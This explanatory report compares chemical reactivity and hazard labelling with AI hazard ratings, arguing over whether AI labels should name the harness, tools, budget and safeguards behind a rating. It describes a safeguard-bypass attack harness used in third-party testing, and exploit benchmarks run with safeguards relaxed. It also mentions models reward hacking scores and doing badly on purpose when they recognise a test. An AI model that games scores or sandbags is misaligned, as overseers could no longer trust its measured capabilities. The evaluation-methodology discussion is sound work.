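# Should an AI hazard label name the tools and test conditions? The comparison with chemical reactivity

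## What "reactive" means in chemistry, and what an AI hazard label says

In chemistry, reactivity means how fast, or whether, a substance reacts with a stated partner under stated conditions. When AI developers release a model, they publish a short rating, such as "High" or "Critical", of how much harm it could help to do. What a model does depends on the software and tools around it, much as what a substance does depends on what it meets. The chemical term includes this dependence in its meaning. The AI ratings specify it loosely or not at all, and people disagree about whether they should specify more.

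IUPAC Gold Book's *reactive* (2025), an entry in the dictionary of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), gives the strict chemical definition. One chemical species is more reactive than another if it has a larger rate constant for a specified elementary reaction, which is a reaction that happens in a single step. The word therefore always compares species in a named reaction. The comparison also needs a set of conditions, which a chemist may state or take as understood. IUPAC rules out using the word for a compound's reactions in general, but it tolerates a looser use that covers how far a reaction goes as well as how fast.

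For a substance X reacting with a partner Z, the rate law is rate = k[X]ᵃ[Z]ᵇ, where k is the rate constant, the brackets stand for concentrations and the exponents are found by experiment. The rate constant depends on temperature but not on concentration: k = A·e^(−E/RT), where E is the energy barrier, T the absolute temperature, R the gas constant and A a factor for how often molecules collide in the right orientation. A ranking by rate constant therefore has to state the temperature, because the order can reverse. Suppose X has a factor A of 10⁸ and a barrier of 50 kilojoules per mole, while a second substance, Y, has a factor of 10¹² (in the same units) and a barrier of 75. At 25 °C the rate constant for X is about 2.4 times the one for Y, but at 100 °C the one for Y is about three times the one for X.

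Other chemical words work the same way. Perrin, Agranat and colleagues (2022), in *Glossary of terms used in physical organic chemistry (IUPAC Recommendations 2021)*, note that nitric acid is an acid in water but a base in sulfuric acid.

"Unreactive" is an equally narrow term. IUPAC Gold Book's *unreactive* (2025) defines it as failing to react with a specified species under specified conditions, and says not to use it to mean "stable". Stability here depends on whether a lower-energy state exists, while reactivity describes whether and how fast a species reacts with a given partner. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen at room temperature is far from its lowest-energy state, water, but remains unreacted until a flame ignites it. The more stable of two species can also react faster with a particular partner.

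Sodium is the classroom case. Drop a piece into water and it fizzes, melts and gives off hydrogen, which often catches fire. Put the same piece under mineral oil and nothing happens. Laboratories store it that way, because sodium does not react with the oil and the oil keeps air and moisture off the metal. When a teacher tells a class that sodium is reactive, this is shorthand for a list: sodium reacts with oxygen, chlorine, hydrochloric acid, water and a good many other common things, at room temperature or over a Bunsen burner. The shorthand works because teacher and class assume the same surroundings. (Even so it leaves something out. Finely divided sodium reacts faster than a lump.)

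Under the IUPAC definition, chemists may leave the conditions unstated if everyone assumes the same ones.

### The parts of an AI test

One task is enough to introduce the terms that AI testing uses for partners and conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's September 2026 model, includes a test called ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges that each start from a known software flaw. The AI agent gets the source materials, a compiled copy of the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to turn these into a working attack on a remote machine and prove that the attack worked by retrieving a secret string from that machine.

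The model is the trained network, which on its own only produces text. The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives the model its task, runs the commands it writes, returns the output to it, keeps notes and tries again after a failure. One model can run in several harnesses. For example, OpenAI runs GPT-6 Astra in Codex, its harness for programming, and in "dots", always-on assistants that each have a cloud computer and a browser.

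Tool access is whatever the harness lets the model reach. On ExploitGym, OpenAI kept the agent offline and blocked it from installing extra software during a run.

The budget is the allowance of time, money, attempts or tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. On ExploitGym, OpenAI capped the tokens but not the time. The budget can change which model scores higher. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, solved more challenges than the older GPT-5.6 Sol when both used a similar number of tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum, 30.3% against 22.1%, by using far more tokens. Their ranking depends on the number of tokens used, just as the ranking of X and Y depends on temperature.

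Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out the best a model can do, by trying other prompts and settings or by training a version that does not refuse. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. In the clearest example in the card, OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on biology laboratory knowledge and used an expert baseline of 80% as the warning line. Astra scored 63.33%, below the line, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the line.

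Besides those refusals, safeguards include filters that block dangerous output and monitoring for misuse. OpenAI relaxes some safeguards for vetted security workers through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. A test result therefore applies to a particular configuration, meaning the combination of model version, harness, tools, budget and safeguards.

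### What stands behind "Critical"

In this report, "hazard label" means any short published rating of how dangerous a model could be. Developers instead refer to capability levels and thresholds.

Hazard, the harm a thing could do, also differs from risk, which includes how likely that harm is in a given use. Sodium is just as hazardous in a jar of oil, but the risk is small while the lid stays on. OpenAI makes a similar distinction without using these words. In *Path to Astra* (2026), posted two days before the release, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which is a rating of hazard. It concluded separately that safeguards made the risk of severe harm low enough for release.

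A model reaches "Critical" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe dangers, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and build working attacks of every severity on previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel cyberattacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Both definitions specify the target and how little a person may help, but they attribute the ability to "the model" without mentioning a harness, a set of tools or a budget.

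In its plain-language gloss, OpenAI does attach a condition, writing that Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access". The phrase appears in the system card, the earlier post and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the launch-day summary. It would be odd in chemistry, rather like calling a metal violently reactive with the right reagent. The statement is true, and readers can see that something is missing, but they can't tell from it whether their own tools are the right ones.

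Later in the card, OpenAI gives much more detail about the test conditions. The evidence closest to the wording of the threshold comes from tests in which OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI names the harness (standard Codex), the effort setting (Ultra), web access and a limit of 64 subagents, which are extra copies that the main agent can assign parts of the job. Astra also had the target's source code and common research tools such as debuggers. The experts supervised for safety and checked results, but could not offer ideas or steer. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the production defences. When asked to adapt the attack to the official release, Astra needed another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

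That is most of what a chemist would ask for. OpenAI gives the hours for these runs, but not the number of tokens, the cost in money or the number of failed attempts. Running 64 subagents for 41 hours could be modestly or enormously expensive, which affects who could afford to repeat it. OpenAI also withheld the product names and detailed configurations, saying that some systems may still be unpatched. That is a fair reason, but it makes it difficult to put full conditions on every label.

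For the other cybersecurity tests the description is thinner, and OpenAI does not name the harness.

| Test | Task | Tools and budget that OpenAI states | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into attacks | Development and debugging tools; five attempts per flaw | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into attacks that run code on a remote target | Offline; a token cap, with no figure in the text; no time limit | Above GPT-5.6 Sol |
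| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function | No source code; one try or four | 99.2% within four tries |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software modelled on OpenAI's internal systems | Source code and isolated test environments | 10 of 22 targets |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | No public internet access | 86 of 226 challenges |

The last row is harder to explain. Irregular, an outside security lab, ran FrontierCyber and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest tier. But OpenAI's experts watched the same model break a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's run had web access and Irregular's did not, but the targets also differed, and probably the budgets, so we can't tell what caused the different results. The comparison does show that a reader who knows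 only the label "Critical" could expect either outcome.

OpenAI says that it based the rating on the benchmarks and the expert-led work together, so the label does not rest on any single configuration. It adds that the scores are a lower bound, because more prompting, further training, longer runs or a different harness could bring out more than the testers saw. "Critical" therefore means that Astra can do at least this much in at least some setup, though a reader may well take the label as a measurement of Astra's capability rather than a minimum.

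Reports also differ in how prominently they disclose the state of the safeguards. OpenAI noted under the benchmark charts in its earlier post that the results reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the default product. The UK's AI Security Institute puts its disclosure in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). One sentence there states that the institute switched the cyber safeguards off and that the results do not reflect performance with them on, as in public deployment.

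OpenAI has since at least made it easier to see which tests bear on the rating. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) puts the evaluations that inform the "Critical" cybersecurity assessment under one heading and "additional informational assessments" under another.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products built on one model, uses two codes for chemical and biological danger. CB-1 covers capabilities related to making non-novel weapons, and CB-2 covers those related to novel ones. Anthropic treats the model as CB-1 and judged that it falls short of CB-2, but admits that the call was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5, the version without the relevant safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Like "Critical", the codes leave out the harness, the tools and the budget, although Anthropic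 says it will note throughout the card whether it tested the version with the extra safeguards or the one without.

OpenAI's biology thresholds do include one condition: who is using the model. A model is "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats. It is "Critical" if it can either help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. So a developer can write a condition into a label's definition when it thinks the condition matters enough.

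Everyone agrees that a model's results depend on its surroundings, but people disagree about how much of this a hazard label should include. Some would follow chemists and name the tools and conditions under which the rating holds. Others doubt that anyone would read such a label and want a shorter one. To make it dependable, they would base the rating on either the strongest setup a user could plausibly bring or a standard test for all models. A third group would rate the deployed system, including its harness and safeguards, instead of the model inside it.

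## How chemical labels deal with reagents and conditions

Regulators have faced the same choice with the label on a drum of chemicals, which has room for only a few short phrases, and they have chosen differently for different hazards.

A chemical label names water when water is what makes the substance react dangerously. Sodium, for example, carries the phrase H260, "In contact with water releases flammable gases which may ignite spontaneously". The phrase comes from the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), a United Nations scheme of hazard classes and fixed phrases that countries write into their own law. The current wording is the same in *GHS Classification (Rev.11, 2025) Summary*, from the US government's chemical database PubChem, and in REACH Online's *Hazard Communication*, which reproduces the European Union's rules.

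The hazard phrases H260 and H261, for substances that give off flammable gas in contact with water, are based on a test at ordinary temperatures. A substance gets H260 if the gas tends to catch fire by itself, or if a kilogram of the substance gives off at least 10 litres of gas within any one minute. Slower substances get H261, which doesn't mention ignition. H261 covers two categories, one starting at 20 litres per kilogram per hour and the other at just over one litre. The faster category has the signal word "Danger" and the slower has "Warning", and only the faster category's label has the instruction "Do not allow contact with water". A reader can therefore learn from the label that the substance reacts with water and roughly how fast, but has to assume the temperature. IUPAC would allow the temperature to be left out, since everyone assumes roughly the same one.

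The EU adds its own phrases. One label from Thermo Fisher Scientific, a laboratory supplier, carries both H260 and EUH014, "Reacts violently with water". Another EU phrase, EUH031, is for substances that give off toxic gas when they touch an acid. Household bleach, for example, releases chlorine when mixed with an acidic toilet cleaner. Phrases like these work because they name very few reagents. Nearly every workplace has water and air, and many have acids.

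A few GHS phrases also include a condition. Some gases can explode without air, and the phrase for the less sensitive ones, H231, adds "at elevated pressure and/or temperature". H252 is for substances that heat themselves "in large quantities". Testers heat a 2.5-centimetre cube and a 10-centimetre cube of the substance at 140 °C, and if only the larger cube heats itself, the substance can get H252, depending on the size of the package. H206 is for explosives that manufacturers have wetted or diluted to make them safer, and it includes the words "increased risk of explosion if desensitizing agent is reduced". An AI label would need a similar phrase for a model that becomes much more dangerous once someone removes its refusal training.

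### A fixed fuel for oxidisers

An oxidiser makes other things burn faster, usually by giving off oxygen. It is therefore dangerous only together with a fuel, but the GHS phrases don't name the fuel. H272, for example, is "May intensify fire; oxidizer". Regulators can omit it because the test used to assign the phrase always uses the same fuel.

The UN test for solids, called O.1, uses cellulose, the main component of paper and cotton, as the fuel. The tester dries cellulose powder and mixes the sample with it in mass ratios of 1:1 and 4:1. The tester then shapes 30 grams of a mixture into a cone about 7 centimetres across, over a loop of wire on a plate that conducts little heat. An electric current heats the wire until the cone burns, for three minutes at most. The tester measures the time from switching on the current to the end of the main reaction, and averages five runs.

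The same tester then burns cones of cellulose mixed with 60%, 40% or 30% potassium bromate, a known oxidiser. Mixtures with more bromate burn faster. A sample goes into Category 1 if the faster of its two mixtures burns in less time than the 60% reference. It goes into Category 2 if that mixture burns at least as fast as the 40% reference, and into Category 3 if it burns at least as fast as the 30% one. A slower sample is not classed as an oxidiser. J. J. Keller (2024), a compliance publisher, reproduces the US transport rule, which sets the threshold at the 30% mixture (three parts bromate to seven parts cellulose). *SW-846 Test Method 1040* gives the US Environmental Protection Agency's version of the test. For liquids, the tester again uses cellulose as the fuel and measures how fast pressure builds up in a closed vessel. According to REACH Online's *Classification criteria*, a liquid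 goes into Category 1 if its mixture ignites spontaneously or builds pressure faster than one made with 50% perchloric acid.

Comparing the sample with a reference gives the ranking some protection against local differences, because a draughty laboratory or a damp batch of cellulose will slow the sample but should slow the reference bromate too. A standard test for AI models would work the same way, with a fixed harness in place of the cellulose.

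Specifying reagents and conditions gives only partial protection, and laboratories have spent years checking how much. The UN introduced O.1, its test for oxidizing solids, in 1995 to replace a similar test from 1986. *Evaluation of the 3rd round robin on solid oxidizer test (UN O.1)*, by Rabe, Simon and colleagues, reports on the third trial of its kind, in which several laboratories tested the same three substances between 2009 and 2011. In the test for oxidizing liquids, the word "cellulose" does not fully specify the fuel, and *Evaluation of the interlaboratory test on the method UN O.2* examines such details as who supplied the cellulose, how long the laboratory dried it and at what temperature. The French expert on the UN committee was still circulating a timetable for more trials in 2014 (United Nations, *Use of cellulose in test O.2 (Tests for oxidizing liquids)*).

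The size of the sample can matter just as much. 911Metallurgist's *Classification Solid and Liquid Oxidizers* reprints older experiments in which chemists burned strips of sawdust mixed with oxidisers. In a strip a quarter of an inch high and half an inch wide, sodium nitrate, potassium nitrate and sodium chlorate hardly sped up the burning. When the chemists doubled both dimensions, the effect appeared. If they had tested only the small strip, they would have recorded three real oxidisers as nearly harmless.

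The form tested also has to match the form sold. *Appendix B to §1910.1200*, part of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) labelling rule, requires companies to classify a solid from tests on the chemical "as presented". A company that tests coarse crystals and then sells a fine powder may need to test again.

Even a well-run test measures only how a substance reacts with cellulose. Pouring glycerol on potassium permanganate, a labelled oxidiser, makes the mixture burst into flame within a minute or so without a match. The hazard phrase on the jar doesn't indicate that this can happen. The label's precautionary phrases do cover the ordinary cases, with advice to keep oxidisers away from clothing and other combustible materials.

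### The second document

The rest goes into the safety data sheet, a 16-section document that the supplier provides with the chemical. Section 10, "Stability and reactivity", covers conditions to avoid (such as heat, shock or static electricity), incompatible materials, possible hazardous reactions and dangerous decomposition products. A sheet for sodium would list water, acids and halogens such as chlorine as incompatible materials. This information is much closer to what chemists mean by "reactive" than anything on the drum, but the supplier writes the entries in its own words and decides how much detail to give.

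CAMEO Chemicals, a free database that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration runs for emergency crews, helps users find out what happens when two particular chemicals meet. It sorts substances into reactive groups, such as strong acids or alcohols. The user picks the chemicals, and the software looks up each pair of groups in a chart. Grouping makes the chart small enough to fill in, since 60 groups form only 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 different pairs. *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), a study by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), puts the number of chemicals on national and international regulatory lists at over 200,000. Those would form about 20 billion pairs, even without accounting for temperature or a third ingredient.

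No similar groups exist for AI harnesses. A developer could name the harness it used, as OpenAI did for its expert-led tests of Astra, but a user with a different harness has no chart to look up the difference.

The user also has to know what the other chemical is. In June 1999 a truck driver brought sodium hydrosulfide solution to Whitehall Leather, a tannery in Michigan. On earlier night shifts the supervisor had received only "pickle acid", the site's name for ferrous sulfate, so he assumed this delivery was the same and sent the driver to the pickle acid tank. The two solutions reacted to produce hydrogen sulfide gas, which killed the driver. A compatibility chart would not have helped the supervisor, because he thought both solutions were the same chemical.

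### When the amount and the package matter

Some substances decompose without another reagent and give off heat, which speeds up the decomposition. For these, chemists use the self-accelerating decomposition temperature (SADT), the lowest air temperature at which this self-heating runs out of control in the packaged substance. In one version of the test, the tester leaves the package in an oven for up to a week. If the middle of the package becomes at least 6 °C hotter than the oven, the oven is at or above the SADT.

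The package matters because the substance makes heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. Suppose a package has volume V, surface area S and a uniform temperature T, and stands in air at temperature Tₐ. It makes heat at the rate V·q·e^(−E/RT), where q is a constant for the substance, E is its energy barrier and R is the gas constant. It loses heat at the rate h·S·(T − Tₐ), where h measures how easily heat passes through the wall. In cool air, the two rates balance when the package is slightly warmer than its surroundings, and its temperature stays there. As the air gets warmer, the balance point rises until the curve for heat production just touches the straight line for heat loss. Above that air temperature, the two rates no longer balance and the package goes into thermal runaway, heating itself faster and faster.

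Where the curve and the line touch, the two rates are equal and so are their slopes. Dividing one equation by the other gives T − Tₐ = RT²/E, which is usually a few degrees. A package can therefore feel barely warm shortly before it runs away.

The SADT depends on a box's size through the ratio V/S, which doubles when every side of the box doubles. Suppose three boxes have the same walls and hold the same substance, the barrier is 120 kilojoules per mole, and the smallest box has an SADT of 49 °C. The equations give an SADT of about 44 °C for a box twice as wide in every direction. For one ten times as wide, they give about 33 °C, which the air can reach on a hot afternoon.

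Regulators settle this by fixing the package size. Under the GHS, a substance is not classed as "self-reactive" if its self-accelerating decomposition temperature (SADT) is above 75 °C in a 50-kilogram package. This makes the figures comparable, but a user with a two-tonne hopper has to work out a new one. The token budget in an AI test raises the same difficulty, since a model that fails with a small budget may succeed with a large one. Chemists at least have an equation for converting the SADT from one package size to another.

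### Lists of dangerous substances

The United States tried a simpler approach in its factory safety rules, and the CSB, which investigates chemical accidents, later reviewed how it had worked. OSHA's 1992 process safety rule applies to flammable materials and 137 listed chemicals. OSHA chose 38 of these for being highly reactive, based on ratings by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA).

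NFPA Standard 704 is the system behind the coloured diamond on tanks and laboratory doors. Each hazard gets a number from 0 to 4, and the yellow quarter was for "reactivity". OSHA listed the chemicals rated 3 or 4 for reactivity in NFPA's 1975 edition.

CSB collected 167 serious incidents from January 1980 to June 2001 in which a chemical reaction went out of control. The incidents killed 108 people. More than half involved chemicals that neither OSHA's process safety rule nor EPA's equivalent covered. CSB found that only about a tenth involved chemicals with the top two NFPA ratings.

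| NFPA rating | Meaning | Share of the 167 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Readily explodes by itself at normal temperature and pressure | 3% |
| 3 | Can explode by itself, but needs a strong trigger or heating in a confined space | 8% |
| 2 | Readily changes violently at raised temperature and pressure | 20% |
| 1 | Normally stable, but can become unstable at raised temperature and pressure | 11% |
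| 0 | Normally stable, even in a fire | 21% |
| Not rated | | 36% |

These figures are weaker evidence against the ratings than they look. Most accidents could involve unrated or low-rated chemicals even if the ratings ranked the dangers well, because factories use far more of them than of highly rated ones. Companies also take more care with a chemical labeled 4. CSB cautioned that its collection was only a sample and would not support conclusions about rates or trends.

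The kinds of accident are a stronger argument against rating one substance at a time. CSB attributed 36% of the incidents to contact between incompatible chemicals, which a rating for a single chemical can't capture. Another 35% were runaway reactions, which depend on cooling, quantity and temperature. Only a quarter of the incidents happened in reactor vessels, where people expect reactions. Most of the others with a known location happened in equipment such as storage tanks, drums, mixers and dryers.

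The explosion at Napp Technologies in Lodi, New Jersey, in April 1995 shows how a list of individual chemicals can miss a dangerous combination. Workers were blending aluminium powder, which NFPA rated 1, with sodium hydrosulfite, which it rated 2. Neither was on OSHA's list. Water got into the blender, probably after a mechanical failure, and the mixture began to heat up and give off gas. It ignited while workers were trying to empty the blender, and five employees died. The company that had ordered the blend had given it an NFPA rating of 3 on its own data sheet.

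NFPA never meant the number for this purpose. It designed the diamond for firefighters, who arrive at a burning building and need to know what the tanks may do. Hampshire College reproduces the older definition, in which the rating measures how readily a material releases energy by itself or in combination with water. Water is the only reagent in the rating, which makes sense because fire crews bring it with them. The rating leaves out every other reagent and most process conditions. In 1996 NFPA renamed it "instability" to make its purpose clearer. The new word also fits chemists' usage better, since the rating is mainly about what a substance does alone. North Dakota State University's page *NFPA Chemical Hazard Labels* still uses the old name, "reactivity".

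CSB concluded that lists of chemicals were an inadequate basis for regulation and that the rules should cover combinations of chemicals and process conditions. NFPA agreed that its rating should not be the sole basis for a regulatory list. Finding an alternative was difficult. EPA had looked for a property of single substances that would indicate reactivity, as flash point does for flammability, and had not found one, so it left reactive hazards off its own list. Two industry groups, the Chemical Manufacturers Association and the American Petroleum Institute, had told OSHA in 1996 that wider coverage would cost a great deal, much of it to small businesses, for little benefit. They had considered several alternatives and found technical problems with each. Oil & Gas Journal's *US CSB continues to call for stronger rules on reactive chemicals* reported that OSHA's head, John Henshaw, called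 the agency's approach "a sound one" after CSB voted to class OSHA's response as unacceptable.

By 2023 neither agency had widened its rule to cover more reactive chemicals, and CSB had investigated 12 more incidents involving chemicals outside both rules, in which 29 people died. CSB then sent OSHA an updated recommendation. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) lists what a company should have to consider, including how fast a reaction gives off heat and gas, the highest safe operating temperature, and the effect of catalysts and contaminants. The list is a good account of what the word "reactive" leaves out, but it is far too long to fit on a drum label.

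### How people use the information

Accident records show how companies use hazard information, but not how well individual workers understand labels. Over 90% of the incidents in CSB's 2002 study involved hazards already described in the published literature. A previously unknown hazard contributed to only one of the 37 incidents for which CSB had information about causes. The companies it surveyed generally did not use the computer tools and reference books that could have warned them. OSHA had cautioned in 1996 that data sheets do not always cover the dangers of mixing or blending.

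A later explosion shows in more detail how trained people can be reassured by a data sheet. On 8 December 2020, a dryer exploded at Optima Belle, a contract manufacturer in Belle, West Virginia, and killed one employee. CSB's *Fatal Chemical Decomposition Reaction and Explosion at Optima Belle LLC* (2023) describes what the company knew beforehand. Optima Belle's client, Clearon, wanted it to remove the water from sodium dichloroisocyanurate dihydrate, a dry bleach, by heating about 4,000 kilograms of it in a closed metal dryer.

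Clearon's data sheet gave a decomposition temperature of 240 to 250 °C. Its entry for hazardous reactions was "Will not occur", although it warned elsewhere that the material might decompose if heated. A separate product bulletin set a storage limit of 60 °C without explaining it. Clearon instructed that the dryer be heated to between 100 and 130 °C, and never above 140 °C. Optima Belle's steam system could not exceed 130 °C, so its staff reasoned that they would stay more than 100 degrees below the decomposition temperature and ruled out overheating as a credible risk.

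The runaway reaction had started by the time the dryer reached 83 °C. In laboratory tests after the accident, the bleach began a runaway reaction at about 81 °C in a closed container. Clearon had also supplied a drying curve, but it came from a 5.6-gram sample at atmospheric pressure. The batch in the dryer was about 700,000 times as large, and its gases were trapped with it.

Listing the figure of 240 °C arguably did more harm than leaving the space blank would have, because Optima Belle used the figure to rule out the danger. A reader could make the same mistake with a low score from a short AI test by taking it as the most the model can do.

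Another supplier's sheet might have helped, depending on which one. CSB compared six for the same substance.

| Supplier | Storage limit on the sheet | Decomposition temperature on the sheet | Recommended for fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearon | None | 240–250 °C | Water |
| B | 52 °C for 24 hours | Above 210 °C; a separate warning that heating over 80 °C can start a self-sustaining decomposition | Water |
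| C | 60 °C | 240–250 °C | Water |
| D | None | 240 °C (for the dried form) | Dry powder |
| E | 40 °C | "Not applicable"; may decompose after long exposure above 40 °C | Water |
| F | 50 °C | 240–250 °C | Water |

Only supplier B gave the warning that mattered in West Virginia. The advice on fires is contradictory, since supplier D recommended dry powder and supplier B told users not to use dry chemical extinguishers at all.

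Optima Belle's staff also searched PubChem, CAMEO Chemicals and the American Chemical Society's website, and one of them told investigators that there "wasn't much information available". CSB's *Status Change Summary* confirms that PubChem did not contain enough information to reveal the hazard. A chart of chemical pairs was a poor place to look anyway, because the bleach could decompose without a second chemical. But when CSB searched the web after the accident, it found estimates of the SADT as low as 45 °C and a European industry file warning that metal containers are pressure-tight and could explode if heated.

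Clearon had better data on this compound in a 1989 report in its files, but the employee who assembled the package for Optima Belle was probably unaware of it. Clearon instead sent a 1968 paper on the dried product. Even that paper described decomposition starting at 60 to 90 °C and a risk of detonation in a tightly sealed system, so a better data sheet might not have been enough. Neither company tried the process on a small scale first. Optima Belle also never calculated whether the dryer could remove the heat or vent the gas from a decomposition, and it did not ask Clearon for the data needed to do so.

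In 2022 Clearon revised its sheet, deleting "Will not occur", lowering the listed decomposition temperature to 220 °C and adding a storage limit of 53 °C. CSB was still not satisfied, because the sheet warned against "excessive heat" and a reader could not tell which of the two temperatures this meant. It asked for the reasoning behind each figure, the circumstances that explained the gap between them, and the energy that the decomposition releases. Solenis, which had bought Clearon, supplied a sheet with this information, and CSB accepted it on 9 June 2026, five and a half years after the explosion (Messer, 2026, *Board Action Report*).

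## The case for naming the tools and conditions

After the explosion at Optima Belle, the CSB wanted the bleach's data sheet to state the conditions for each temperature it listed. The case for naming tools and conditions on an AI hazard label starts with a similar problem. A test score depends on both the model and the harness, so naming only the model implies a broader result than anyone tested.

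In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain how this happens on long tasks. The model keeps nothing from one step to the next unless the harness puts it back into the model's input. If a command fails on step 12 and the harness reports the failure only on step 20, the model builds on a mistake for eight steps. Zhang and colleagues call this delay "control lag", and a better model doesn't shorten it because it comes from the harness.

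They write a score as B(M, H), where M is the model and H the harness. Across a set of models and harnesses, the variance of the scores (a measure of their spread) splits into three parts:

variance of B = model part + harness part + interaction part

The model part measures how much the models differ once their scores are averaged over the harnesses. The harness part does the same for harnesses, averaging over the models. The interaction part is what remains, which is large when a harness helps some models more than others. For example, a harness that makes a model check its own work should help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. Leaving H off the label is harmless only if the harness and interaction parts are both small. When Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses, the harness part was several times as large as the model part.

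Their argument is about leaderboards, where developers compete for the top score, and it covers only long tasks and models of similar ability. A hazard rating compares a model with a threshold, so it matters less which of two models ranks higher, but the harness can still determine which side of the threshold a model falls on. Suppose a company treats 50% on a hacking test as its warning line, and its model scores 35% in a simple harness and 60% in a better one. Both results are correct, but the company has to base the rating on one of them, and a reader who sees only the model's name can't tell which.

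### OpenAI's guidance for outside testers

OpenAI publishes its "Critical" rating without naming a harness, but it has also written some of the most detailed advice on how to describe one. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI asks outside organisations that test advanced models to state in each report what claim the test supports, because different claims need different harnesses.

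| Claim | Setup it needs | What the report should give |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The setup, the effort allowed, tokens, cost and time, and why the setup is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, budget, cost and known limitations |
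| The safeguards hold | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | The safeguards tested, the attack strategy, the harness and the budget |

"Critical" is a claim about what a model can do, so by OpenAI's table it requires testing with the strongest credible setup and describing that setup. A shared harness is fine for comparing models but can understate what each can do, so poor results from ten models in one simple harness don't show that none of them is dangerous.

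OpenAI's example of a good shared setup comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is expected to complete at a given success rate. It uses the same tasks and scoring for every model and a small set of reusable harnesses. When METR expanded the tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models.

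OpenAI cites AISI's safeguard tests of GPT-5.5, an earlier model. AISI's experts used Codex to build an attack harness that inserted a pattern that bypassed the safeguards, kept it in place between turns and applied it to the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. The harness drew forbidden answers across the set. A tester who entered one simple prompt at a time might have concluded that the safeguards worked. OpenAI also warns that a tester with far more money than any real attacker could make the danger look worse than it is.

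OpenAI would like future standards to require these details, subject to security and confidentiality:

- the claim, and enough about the tasks to show what skill they test;
- the model, its reasoning setting, its tools, its harness and its safeguards;
- the budget, in turns, tokens, attempts, hours and money;
- the methods testers used to draw out the result;
- the checks they made for misleading scores.

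The budget entry also includes the expected cost of one success, where testers can work it out. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, an attacker spends c/p on average per success. A model that succeeds 2% of the time at $50 an attempt therefore costs $2,500 per success, while one that succeeds 60% of the time at $10,000 an attempt costs about $16,700. The model with the lower success rate is cheaper for the attacker, at least for tasks such as hacking, where the attacker can easily see which attempt worked.

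Chemists have little need for some of the checks in the last entry. A model can earn credit by exploiting a shortcut in the scoring, which testers call reward hacking. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes were reward hacking. The answers may also have been in the model's training data, or the model may refuse the task or do badly on purpose because it recognises a test. Some tasks are broken. Naming the harness doesn't correct these faults, so a label would need both the conditions and some assurance that the testers had checked for them.

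### Rules for the full report

Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" to go with every benchmark score for an AI agent. It has seven headings:

| Heading | What the developer describes |
|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, how it is isolated, and limits on steps |
| Tool | The tools, their instructions and how they report errors |
| Context | How much text the model sees, and how the harness shortens or retrieves it |
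| Scheduling | The main loop and the rules for retrying |
| Observability | The records that the harness keeps |
| Verification | Checks on the model's output |
| Governance | Permissions, and the points where a person must approve |

The card is meant to describe the harness each developer used without requiring them all to use the same one. Two developers with different scores could compare their cards to see where their setups differ, although the cards alone wouldn't show which difference affected the scores. To find that out, Zhang and colleagues want at least two models tested in each of two harnesses, with everything else held constant.

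Government testing bodies have given overlapping advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. The document advises outside testers to record the model version, reasoning effort, prompts and scoring settings, and to state whether the safeguards were on or off and justify the choice. It also advises them to record which company's computers ran the model, because two providers can serve the same model with different limits on text length or different numerical precision, and get materially different results.

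The network also advises testers to try out prompts and settings on one part of the test, typically 70 to 80% of the questions, and to report results only from the questions they set aside. Otherwise they may end up with a prompt that suits only the questions it was tuned on, and a score that is too high. The network also advises them to record the settings they rejected as well as those they used.

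This advice covers much less than a hazard label would need to. The network's document deals with tests that software can score automatically. It leaves out tests of agents that use tools over many steps, which are the tests behind "Critical". It also does not explain how to interpret results, so a developer who followed it fully would still have no guidance on turning a score into a rating.

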